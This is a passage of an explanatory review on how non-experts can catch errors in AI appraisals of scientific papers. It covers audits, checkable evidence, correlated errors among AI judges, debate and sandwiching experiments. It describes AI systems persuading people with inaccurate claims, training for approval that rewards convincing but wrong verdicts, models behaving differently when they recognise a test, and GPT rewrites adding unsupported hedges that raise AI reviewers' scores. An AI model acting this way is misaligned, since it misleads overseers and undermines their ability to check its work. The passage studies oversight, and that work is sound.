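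After researching the model's answers, participants were more confident in them than before, even when the answers were wrong. Offering the second wave of participants $15 for each correct answer did not prevent this. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, and suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims. The result shows that participants' research failed to correct the errors, but it is weaker evidence of why. A wrong answer to a hard legal question may have a good deal of real support online, which could mislead an unbiased reader too.

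Ten other people did the same research without seeing the model's answers. Their average was also 73%, though with so few people the 95% interval runs from about 64% to 82%. Their scores varied much more than those of the 106 people who had seen the answers. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the larger group, and two scored 50% and 58%. Seeing an answer that is right 75% of the time seems to pull people towards 75%, which helps weaker participants and holds back stronger ones. This reading is tentative because the researchers did not assign people to this group at random.

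In an earlier, more encouraging experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), people working with a language model outperformed both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the experiment's data on factual questions and found that people did worse when they exchanged more than one message with the model. They suspect that participants mostly answered the questions they already knew and deferred to the model on the rest. That strategy works when people know things the model does not, but it is little help to an overseer who cannot judge the paper.

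Wider research on people working with AI supports this. Recchia and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), in which combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. When the AI was the better one, adding a person usually lowered accuracy. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) cites work by Bansal and colleagues showing that updating to a more accurate model can fail to improve joint performance if the new model behaves differently from what its users have learned to expect. For example, an overseer who had learned to distrust an old model's comments on statistics might go on rejecting them after they had become reliable.

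### What makes AI persuasive

The advisers in those experiments were old models that mostly just explained their answers. Current models can be highly persuasive when asked to be. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI system trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again.

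Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved people's agreement 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did. The AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes. Forty-three of them later practised against the AI that had beaten them, but their results did not improve significantly. In a separate experiment on charitable giving, AI raised donations by 21 pence per pound available, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

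The AI's advantage most likely comes from how much information it provides. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. But the researchers never varied the number of claims separately from length and speed, so the evidence that claims in particular matter is weaker than the evidence that overall volume does. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes earlier experiments that also found that factual detail mattered more than personalisation or model size.

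The most worrying result for an overseer is that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. When more of a partner's claims were false, people were barely more likely to feel that the partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with people feeling they had learned a lot.

These experiments did not measure how people respond to scientific appraisals, so they provide no estimate of r or w for verdicts on papers. Support for a policy depends partly on values, so a change of mind is not an error. The researchers told the AI to persuade, whereas an appraiser is normally told to assess. Participants were not asked to check anything and could not earn money by being right. The experiments do suggest that an overseer should not treat the number of specific points in an appraisal as a sign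 of its quality. That matters because AI reviewers can make dozens of points about a single paper, as GPT-5.5 did in Litvak's test.

The AI's effect on attitudes also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. This fading would not help an overseer who had already accepted a paper or changed a patient's treatment because of an appraisal.

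### AI feedback to conference reviewers

The largest experiment on how AI advice affects people who appraise papers took place at ICLR 2025, the machine-learning conference. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) built a system based on Claude Sonnet 3.5 that commented on reviews instead of papers. It looked for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. The researchers randomly chose about half of the 44,831 reviews to receive this feedback. An hour after a reviewer submitted one of these reviews, the system privately sent them suggestions, which they could ignore.

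Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 26.6% changed their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. The comparison is slightly uneven because the 26.6% excludes reviews the system already considered good enough, but the difference is too large to be explained by that exclusion. Two AI researchers who did not know which version was which preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 pairs. Those pairs came only from reviewers who adopted most of the suggestions, so the result does not describe the typical review.

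The feedback changed the wording of reviews much more than their verdicts. The average change in score did not differ significantly between the feedback group and the other reviews. Papers with at least one review in the feedback group had an acceptance rate of 32.3%, compared with 30.8% for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The system also rarely pointed out mistaken criticisms, because it could do so only when the mistake was certain and it could quote the passage that settled the matter.

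Thakkar and colleagues measured whether reviews became clearer, more specific and more engaging to authors, but not whether the criticisms were right. Clearer criticisms are not necessarily more accurate. One reviewer had complained that a method was tested only on image classification. The system suggested two questions about other visual tasks as an example, and the reviewer pasted them into the review word for word. Another reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. When the system pointed out that the paper already reported results for Llama 2, the reviewer asked for Llama 3 instead. Both reviews became more specific, but a reader could easily take the added detail as a sign that the reviewer had read the paper more closely.

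Reviewers were lukewarm about the feedback. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 of them for *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* On a 7-point scale where 4 is neutral, respondents rated the feedback 4.5 for relevance and 4.2 for usefulness, and only the relevance rating was significantly above neutral. Most who explained why they hadn't revised their reviews thought the suggestions were redundant or unhelpful. One who did revise reported "Some language changes, but not my decisions". More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise. The sample is unusual, since 57% of respondents said they had made changes, about twice the rate in the experiment.

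The ICLR system never told reviewers whether to accept a paper, so they had no AI verdict to resist. The comparison therefore does not show that experts resist AI advice and lay people do not. Having formed an opinion first does not explain the difference between the groups either, because Recchia and colleagues' participants had also recorded an answer before they consulted the model.

### Reviewers who see an AI's rating

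Risk-of-bias tools present a verdict. In *Machine learning to help researchers evaluate biases in clinical trials*, Soboczenski, Trikalinos and colleagues (2019) asked 41 volunteers, most of them experienced in systematic reviews, to rate four trials each. For two of the four, chosen at random, the volunteers saw ratings and highlighted passages from RobotReviewer, a trained classifier. The volunteers kept 301 of RobotReviewer's 328 ratings (91%).

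That figure cannot show how well the volunteers checked the ratings, because the study had no independent answer key. If 91% of RobotReviewer's ratings were correct, the volunteers could have caught every mistake. If only 80% were correct, they must have accepted more than half of the wrong ones, even if they accepted every correct one.

Soboczenski and colleagues argue that the volunteers were paying attention. With RobotReviewer's help, they still took over 12 minutes per trial, only about 25% less than without it after adjusting for differences between people, and they edited more than a third of the highlighted passages. But someone can edit a highlighted passage without questioning the rating beside it, and two participants warned that the highlights might make reviewers lazy or stop them reading the full text. The researchers analysed agreement with RobotReviewer's ratings only on trials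 where people had seen its suggestions. Comparing this with agreement on the trials people rated unaided would have shown how far the suggestions changed their minds.

*Automating risk of bias assessment in systematic reviews* (Jardim, Rose and colleagues, 2022) followed six reviewers through two real reviews at Norway's public health institute. The reviewers accepted 83% of RobotReviewer's ratings and 81% of each other's, and the researchers conclude that the tool was as accurate as a human reviewer. But the reviewers were told to read its ratings before giving their own, so the tool may have influenced the judgments used to measure its accuracy. The researchers had wanted a comparison group that worked without the tool, but neither project's leader would agree to one. The reviewers still changed about one in six of the tool's ratings, so its influence was not complete, and they remained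 unenthusiastic about adopting it even after seeing the results.

Li, Chen and colleagues had two clinicians check a language model's ratings. Their study comes closest to providing the two acceptance rates in the formula. For both clinicians, r was 100%, while w was 69% for one and 58% for the other.

None of these studies gave reviewers ratings that the researchers knew to be wrong. An experiment could do this by randomly showing each reviewer a correct rating, an incorrect rating or no rating for the same trial, with equally polished explanations for both ratings. The reviewers who saw no rating would show how often people make the same mistake unaided. The difference between that rate and the rate among reviewers who saw the incorrect rating would measure the harm done by a convincing mistake.

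### Training an appraiser to win approval

Developers often train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers. If those people cannot tell whether an appraisal is correct, the training rewards appraisals for looking correct. Suppose a model can write appraisals in two styles. The cautious style is right 85% of the time, and evaluators approve of 70% of its verdicts. The confident style is right 80% of the time, and evaluators approve of 90%. Training for approval therefore favours the less accurate style, which training against known answers would not do.

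Roger (2024) proposed a demanding version of open consultancy, described by Recchia and colleagues, that would build this pressure into an experiment. A model chooses an answer and justifies it, an evaluator estimates how likely the answer is to be right, and the model's reward is that estimate. Neither Recchia and colleagues nor Kenton and colleagues trained their advisers this way, so their results may understate how convincing a wrong adviser can be.

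The argument does not prove that training on approval makes appraisals less accurate. If evaluators approve of right verdicts much more often than wrong ones, approval and accuracy will mostly rise together. The danger is greatest when evaluators can't check the facts, and Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that such people may reward the quantity of information. Satisfaction surveys, such as Biswas and colleagues' survey at the AAAI conference, would have the same weakness if used as a training signal.

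### Explanations with weak grounds

An explanation should help an overseer by giving them something to check, but it can mislead them if most of its details are true yet irrelevant to the verdict. In Recchia and colleagues' second experiment, one of GPT-4's answers compared two Lojban translations of a sentence about crying at a funeral. It began by confirming that both had translated "At the funeral, I" correctly. An overseer could have checked this and found it true, but both translations started with the same words, so it gave no reason to prefer either.

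Suppose an appraisal makes six factual claims and reaches the wrong verdict because one of them is false. An overseer who checks two at random has a one-in-three chance of picking the false one. Otherwise, they find that both claims are true and may become more confident in the wrong verdict. If the appraisal had made only the claim its verdict depended on, the same effort would have exposed the mistake.

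A verdict can also be right while its explanation is poorly supported, as Liang, Sheffield and colleagues' test of GPT-5 suggested. An overseer who knew only that the ratings were accurate could easily trust the explanations too much.

### Appraisers swayed by a paper's wording

AI appraisers can also be persuaded, because they read text written to convince a reviewer. Baumann and colleagues found that largely stylistic rewriting raised AI reviewers' scores. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) identifies one kind of wording that seems to have this effect.

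Researchers took 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that first appeared before ChatGPT's release, and had 12 language models revise them to hold up under peer review. Recent GPT models added many qualifications that nothing in the original paragraph supported, such as a remark that the results do not by themselves establish some conclusion. In paragraphs analysing results, the human authors wrote 0.04 of these qualifications per 100 words, while GPT-6 Astra wrote 1.30. It also withdrew 7.9% of the authors' claims and toned down another 38%. When the prompt asked only for polishing, the models added no such qualifications.

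AI reviewers gave higher scores to rewrites that addressed a reviewer's likely concerns. The scores fell when the researchers removed just the qualifications, which suggests that the cautious wording itself had raised them. In a small study, human readers found the same rewrites harder to read.

Two PhD students compared GPT-6 Astra's versions with the full papers and found that most of the claims it had withdrawn were overstated, so an AI reviewer would have been right to reward those changes. But they judged most of the added qualifications to be redundant. The experiments behind the paper were the same in every version, so a higher score for redundant caution gives an overseer no evidence about whether the finding is true. Authors who know what an AI appraiser rewards could also deliberately tailor their papers to it.

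## How overseers without the expertise can catch errors

Non-expert overseers can test an appraiser on papers with known answers, insist on evidence that anyone can check, or have appraisers challenge each other. Each method takes effort and misses certain errors, but all three require less knowledge of the field than reading an appraisal more closely. Close reading is a poor way for a non-expert to find mistakes because a wrong verdict can come with plenty of accurate detail.

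### Audits with known answers

An overseer who regularly sends papers to an appraiser can slip in some whose correct verdicts are already known, and count how often the appraiser gets them wrong. The counting takes no expertise, but an expert must first establish the correct verdicts. A journal or a health agency could pay for that, but a doctor with one paper to judge probably could not, and would have to rely on someone else's audit.

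The test papers should look like the others and arrive unannounced. A model that recognises a test may behave differently, and a company that knows the test papers can tune its product to them. Litvak released the psychology papers and their planted errors, knowing this would spoil them for later tests, and suggests planting errors in ten new papers instead.

An appraiser with error rate e has a (1 − e)ⁿ chance of making no mistakes on n randomly chosen cases. If e is 5% and n is 60, that chance is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, and it is smaller for higher error rates. An overseer who sees no mistakes in 60 cases can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 5%. One mistake in 60 raises that limit to about 8%, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300 cases without a mistake.

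This single error rate combines missed flaws and false alarms. If 30 of the 60 papers are flawed and 30 are sound, a perfect score shows only that the appraiser misses fewer than about 10% of flawed papers and wrongly flags fewer than about 10% of sound ones. When one paper in 20 has a serious flaw, a 10% false-alarm rate makes most warnings wrong. Ruling out a false-alarm rate above 2% requires about 150 sound papers, which are hard to find because an expert has to confirm that each one has no serious flaw.

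The result also applies only to cases like those in the sample. In Alharbi's test of two older models, Pixtral-Large found about 70% of the invalid statistical claims and p-value errors, but neither model found any of the places where the text reversed a trend. An audit that used only p-value errors would not have revealed that failure. If the overseer spreads 60 flawed papers across six types of error, each type gets ten, and a perfect score on those ten papers rules out only miss rates above about 26% for that type.

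An audit made up of blatant errors would make an appraiser look better than it is. Three of the strongest systems that Zubeldia and colleagues tested found only 57 to 73% of the subtle errors, and almost every system did better on blatant ones.

Audits also go out of date. Litvak points out that companies update some models without changing their names, and that the two commercial reviewing tools gave no version number. An overseer would therefore learn more from a few test papers every month than from a single large audit, provided someone keeps supplying new papers.

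### Evidence that a non-expert can check

An overseer can require the appraiser to support each claim with a quotation, a calculation or a citation. A text search shows whether the quoted sentence is in the paper, a spreadsheet can repeat the calculation, and a library database shows whether the cited work exists. These checks are good at catching things the appraiser made up, but much worse at showing whether the evidence supports the verdict.

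In the study by Kim and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 wrongly claimed that the air-pollution paper had not corrected a bias. It supported the claim with a real sentence about the researchers' use of "empirical formulas and future pollutant concentration data". An overseer who searched for the sentence would have found it and might have trusted the criticism more, but the sentence didn't show whether the correction appeared elsewhere.

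When an appraiser claims that a paper left something out, the overseer can ask a second system to look for it, since a single quotation can disprove the claim. In this case, the second system might have found the passage that adjusts the modelled pollution to match measurements from 2012 to 2017, and a non-expert could probably see that this answers the complaint. If the second system finds nothing, the claim remains unproven, because both systems may have overlooked the same passage.

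A quotation can also be relevant without showing which rating is correct. In the LogiMed-RoB benchmark, a model and an expert cited the same sentence about a diabetes trial but gave opposite ratings. Choosing between them required medical knowledge that the sentence did not contain.

High ratings for evidence can also be misleading. Experts in Kim and colleagues' study judged that 97% of GPT-5.2's criticisms came with enough evidence, but they rated the evidence only for criticisms they had already accepted as correct and at least slightly significant. The ratings therefore cannot show whether wrong criticisms come with visibly weaker evidence, which an overseer needs to know.

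Faulty reasoning can warn overseers that an answer is wrong, if they are able to recognise it. *Risk of Bias Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies Using QUADAS 2* tested four models on 11 questions about each of ten studies of diagnostic tests. On average, 73% of the answers were right for the right reasons, 3% were right for the wrong reasons, and 24% were wrong. If wrong answers usually come with faulty reasoning, most answers with faulty reasoning will be wrong. The 3% is far below LogiMed-RoB's "blind guess" rates, probably because people judged the reasoning in this study, whereas the benchmark counted matching sentences. Those people were experts, though, and a non-expert would presumably have missed some of the faulty reasoning.

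Even checking numbers can be hard. In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, two reviewers judged whether each item that models had extracted from studies was right. They agreed on 90 to 96% of the background facts, but on only 76 to 87% of the outcome data, depending on the model. When they disagreed, one of them must have been mistaken, so at 76% agreement their average error rate was at least 12%. Papers often report a result for several groups or time points, and a checker has to know which one the question refers to.

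### Comparing several appraisers

An overseer can give the same paper to several appraisers and call in an expert only when they disagree. This saves expert time, but it fails when all the appraisers make the same mistake.

Suppose that 100 papers have serious flaws and that each of three appraisers misses 30 of them. In the first column below, they miss papers independently. In the second, 20 of the papers have a kind of flaw that none of the appraisers can detect, and each appraiser independently misses one in eight of the other 80.

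| Verdicts on the 100 flawed papers | Independent misses | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| All three flag the paper | 34 | 54 |
| They disagree, so an expert decides | 63 | 26 |
| None flags the paper | 3 | 20 |

When the appraisers share a blind spot, they let 20 flawed papers through instead of 3. They also agree on 74 papers instead of 37, which an overseer could easily take as a sign of reliability. Additional appraisers with the same blind spot would miss the same 20 flawed papers.

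Litvak's results fall between these two cases. Together, the 11 systems found 93 of the 100 errors, 22 more than the best system found alone, so they clearly differed in what they missed. But if they had missed errors independently at their individual rates, the chance of all 11 missing a given error would have been about 1 in 6,500, and together they would almost certainly have found all 100.

The choice of systems also matters. Running the same model three times found no additional errors. Refine.ink, a commercial tool, found only 57 errors on its own, but it caught more of the errors that the best model missed than any other system did. It cost about $50 per paper, compared with 30 cents for GPT-5.5.

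Pooling can help even when AI reviewers largely agree on the main criticisms, because they can still differ on the lesser ones. Kim and colleagues found that AI reviewers repeat one another far more than human reviewers do. Part of the reason this is compatible with Litvak's results is that Kim's AI reviewers could make only five criticisms per paper and often chose the same ones. Most of Litvak's systems made at least 20 comments per paper, which left room for less obvious problems that the others had missed.

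Pooling also helps only if someone can tell which comments are right. Litvak counted an error as found if any system reported it, and could check the reports against an answer key, which an overseer wouldn't have. The systems made more than 3,600 comments on the ten papers, including duplicates, and nobody checked how many of the comments outside the answer key were correct. Acting on every warning also increases false alarms. If three appraisers each wrongly flag 10% of sound papers, independently of one another, 27% of sound papers get at least one false flag. A majority vote reduces false alarms but throws out real errors that only one appraiser found.

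*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) illustrates how many correct answers a majority vote can lose. For 98.4% of the legal questions, at least one of 15 models answered correctly. The majority answer was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. Some of the loss probably came from weak models outvoting strong ones, so a vote among equally good models might do better.

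Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth. If a panel has n judges and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, its effective size is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

In one study, AI judges chose the better of two AI-written responses. Ten judges, made from five small models with two prompts each, had an average error correlation of 0.206, which made them equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91 to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) similarly found that nine AI judges provided about two independent votes, and that adding judges beyond five helped little.

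Choosing models from different companies may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors, but so do more accurate models. Among the strong models that Hossain and colleagues tested, errors were about as correlated between companies (0.42) as among Google's Gemini models (0.40). Adding weaker models made a panel's errors more independent, but the mixed panel's majority vote was right slightly less often than that of the three strong models from different companies (91.5% against 93.3%).

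If an expert reviews only the questions on which two AI models disagree, the expert won't catch errors the models share. In *A comparative benchmark of DeepSeek-R1 on the USMLE*, two models gave the same answer to 257 of 321 medical exam questions, and 244 of those answers were right. If an expert had answered the other 64 questions perfectly, overall accuracy would have been 96%. The expert would not have seen the 13 questions on which both models gave the same wrong answer.

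The overseer should therefore also send the expert a random sample of the verdicts on which the appraisers agree. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find mistakes that judges share. The reasons behind matching verdicts need checking too. Adam and colleagues read GPT-5-mini's justifications only where its rating differed from the experts', so they would not have noticed a right rating given for a wrong reason.

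### Debate

In a debate, two advisers argue for opposing answers and the overseer decides who is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie, which would give the adviser with the true answer an advantage.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues tested this with claims about COVID-19. They asked 68 people, half with mainstream views on the pandemic and half with sceptical ones, whether particular claims were true. In debate sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, citing sources, and the participant could question them. In consultancy sessions, a single copy argued for an assigned answer.

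In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used claims about ten scientific and technological developments, including lab-grown embryo models and images of black holes. Their human experiments had 507 participants in total. The two groups in the table below chose between a true and a false statement, then either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned one copy, and chose again.

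| Study | Method | Judgments | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 448 | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 80 | 51.25% | 48.75% |

In both studies, accuracy rose after debate and fell slightly after consultancy. In the COVID-19 study, debate's advantage came mainly from people with mainstream views, whose final accuracy was 71.1% after debate and 55.9% after consultancy. For sceptics, the figures were 69.0% and 64.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

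The two groups in the later study are harder to compare, because the debate group started out 10 points lower and had more room to improve. The final accuracies of 57.6% and 48.75% do not differ significantly. The changes of mind are more informative. After debate, 19 of the 54 people who started with the wrong answer switched to the right one (35%), and 4 of the 38 who started with the right answer gave it up (11%). After consultancy, 16 of 39 switched to the right answer (41%) and 18 of 41 gave it up (44%). A single adviser corrected people about as often as a debate did, but talked them out of right answers four times as often. Consultancy also raised average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, although accuracy did not improve.

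An adviser who is usually right can help an overseer as much as a debate does, or more. Rahman and colleagues' published breakdown implies that participants accepted about 84% of the consultant's right answers and 63% of its wrong ones. At those rates, participants would have been as accurate with a consultant that was right 70% of the time as they were with debate, and 75% accurate with one that was right 80% of the time. Debate is therefore most useful when the overseer does not know how reliable an appraiser is, or suspects that it does badly on a particular kind of paper.

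An overseer could save time by having a weaker but trusted AI model judge the debate. Carro and colleagues got mixed results from this. When the judges had no instructions about what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, but the much smaller Gemma 3 4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's also fell, from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop was not statistically significant. Panels of seven AI judges did no better than panels of three.

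AI judges did better in the COVID-19 study. They were right 78.5% of the time when told to adopt the background and beliefs of particular people, and 69.8% of the time without such a persona. Human participants were right 70.1% of the time. The AI judges may have done better in this study because the debaters had source documents to draw on. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information, and the AI judges in their study probably already knew many of the facts.

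Combining human judges looks more promising. Carro and colleagues put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and weighted their votes by confidence. Accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy. Judgments made with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judgments, so an overseer who is still unsure after a debate has good reason to ask an expert.

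Judging a paper is harder than the tasks in these experiments, which asked people to choose between two answers to a narrow factual question. Carro and colleagues also wrote their own statements and did not have subject experts check them. A risk-of-bias rating has three possible values, and experts often disagree about which is right. Debate should work better on narrower questions, such as whether a paper corrected for a known bias, because an adviser who is right can quote the passage that proves it.

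### People and AI systems checking each other

Instead of having AI systems argue with each other, a journal or conference could have people and AI systems check each other's reviews. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, propose that whoever writes a criticism should not also decide how much it counts. Their system has two separate tracks:

- An AI system writes a critique without a score. People then assess the critique and rate the paper.
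- People write critiques. An AI system, which does not see their scores, then works out what rating each critique implies and looks for unsupported or mistaken claims.

A senior reviewer sees the results of both tracks and makes the decision.

The researchers tried this on one paper that ICLR had rejected in 2025, using ChatGPT 5.1, four new human supervisors and an experienced senior reviewer. The original reviewers had given the paper 3, 6, 6 and 8 out of 10. The supervisors, who had all read the same AI critique, gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The narrower range may mean that the critique made their opinions more alike, so their ratings should not count as four independent opinions.

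In the other track, the AI system found possible problems in all four original reviews. The biggest mismatch was in the review that gave a score of 3. The system inferred a 6 from its text and flagged the review as superficial, inaccurate and misguided. A non-expert could use this kind of mismatch, because they can ask why mild criticisms led to a harsh score without knowing whether the criticisms are right. But the study had no correct answer for the paper or the reviews, so it cannot show whether the flags were justified.

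All four supervisors found the work easier than writing a full review, but two never opened the paper, and one thought the process made their output worse. When the researchers had the AI system check its own critique, it found nothing wrong and gave the paper an 8. One case proves little, but it is a reason not to rely on an AI system to check its own appraisals.

The study used only one paper and four supervisors, so it shows only that the procedure can be carried out. It also provides little evidence about overseers without expertise, because the supervisors were AI researchers and a doctoral student in AI security. People could rate the paper before reading the AI critique to reduce the critique's influence, but that would eliminate much of the time saved.

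### Testing the methods by "sandwiching"

"Sandwiching", an experimental design that Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, could test all these methods. Non-experts do a task with help from an AI system that knows more about it than they do, and experts who know more than the system score the results afterwards. The system's ability is thus sandwiched between that of the two groups. The experts give no help during the task, so the experiment shows how well a method would work when no expert is available.

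Researchers could test ways of checking AI appraisals of scientific papers by randomly assigning journalists or civil servants to groups. One group would work without AI, another would see only the AI's verdict, and others would also get checkable evidence, a second appraiser's verdict or a debate. Experts would assess the same papers without seeing anyone's answers. A method would be worth using if it made people more accurate than both the unaided group and the AI system alone.

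The second comparison is essential because deferring to a good model already works well. Bowman and colleagues' early sandwiching experiment seemed to pass this test, but Recchia and colleagues' reanalysis suggests that participants' own knowledge helped. An experiment on papers should therefore use topics that participants know little about.

The study would also need about 1,100 independent judgments per group to reliably detect an improvement from 75% to 80% accuracy. Adding groups need not create more work for the experts, since they assess each paper once and the researchers can score everyone's judgments against that assessment.

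Some studies have used parts of this design. Rahman and colleagues had non-experts work with AI on claims that experts had checked against journal articles, but the participants judged single claims instead of whole papers. Li, Chen and colleagues tested a risk-of-bias model against an expert reference standard, but included no non-experts and no unaided group. Kim and colleagues had experts score AI criticisms of papers, but did not test whether non-experts could tell good criticisms from bad ones.

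Sandwiching depends on experts who are more reliable than the AI system, and this is becoming harder to guarantee. Experts often disagree about risk of bias, and the best current models find far more known errors in clinical trials than typical human reviewers do. If the experts are wrong and the AI system is right, a non-expert who trusted the system will be scored as wrong. Researchers can reduce this problem by including papers with planted errors or findings with new, unpublished replication results, so that at least some scores do not depend on expert opinion.
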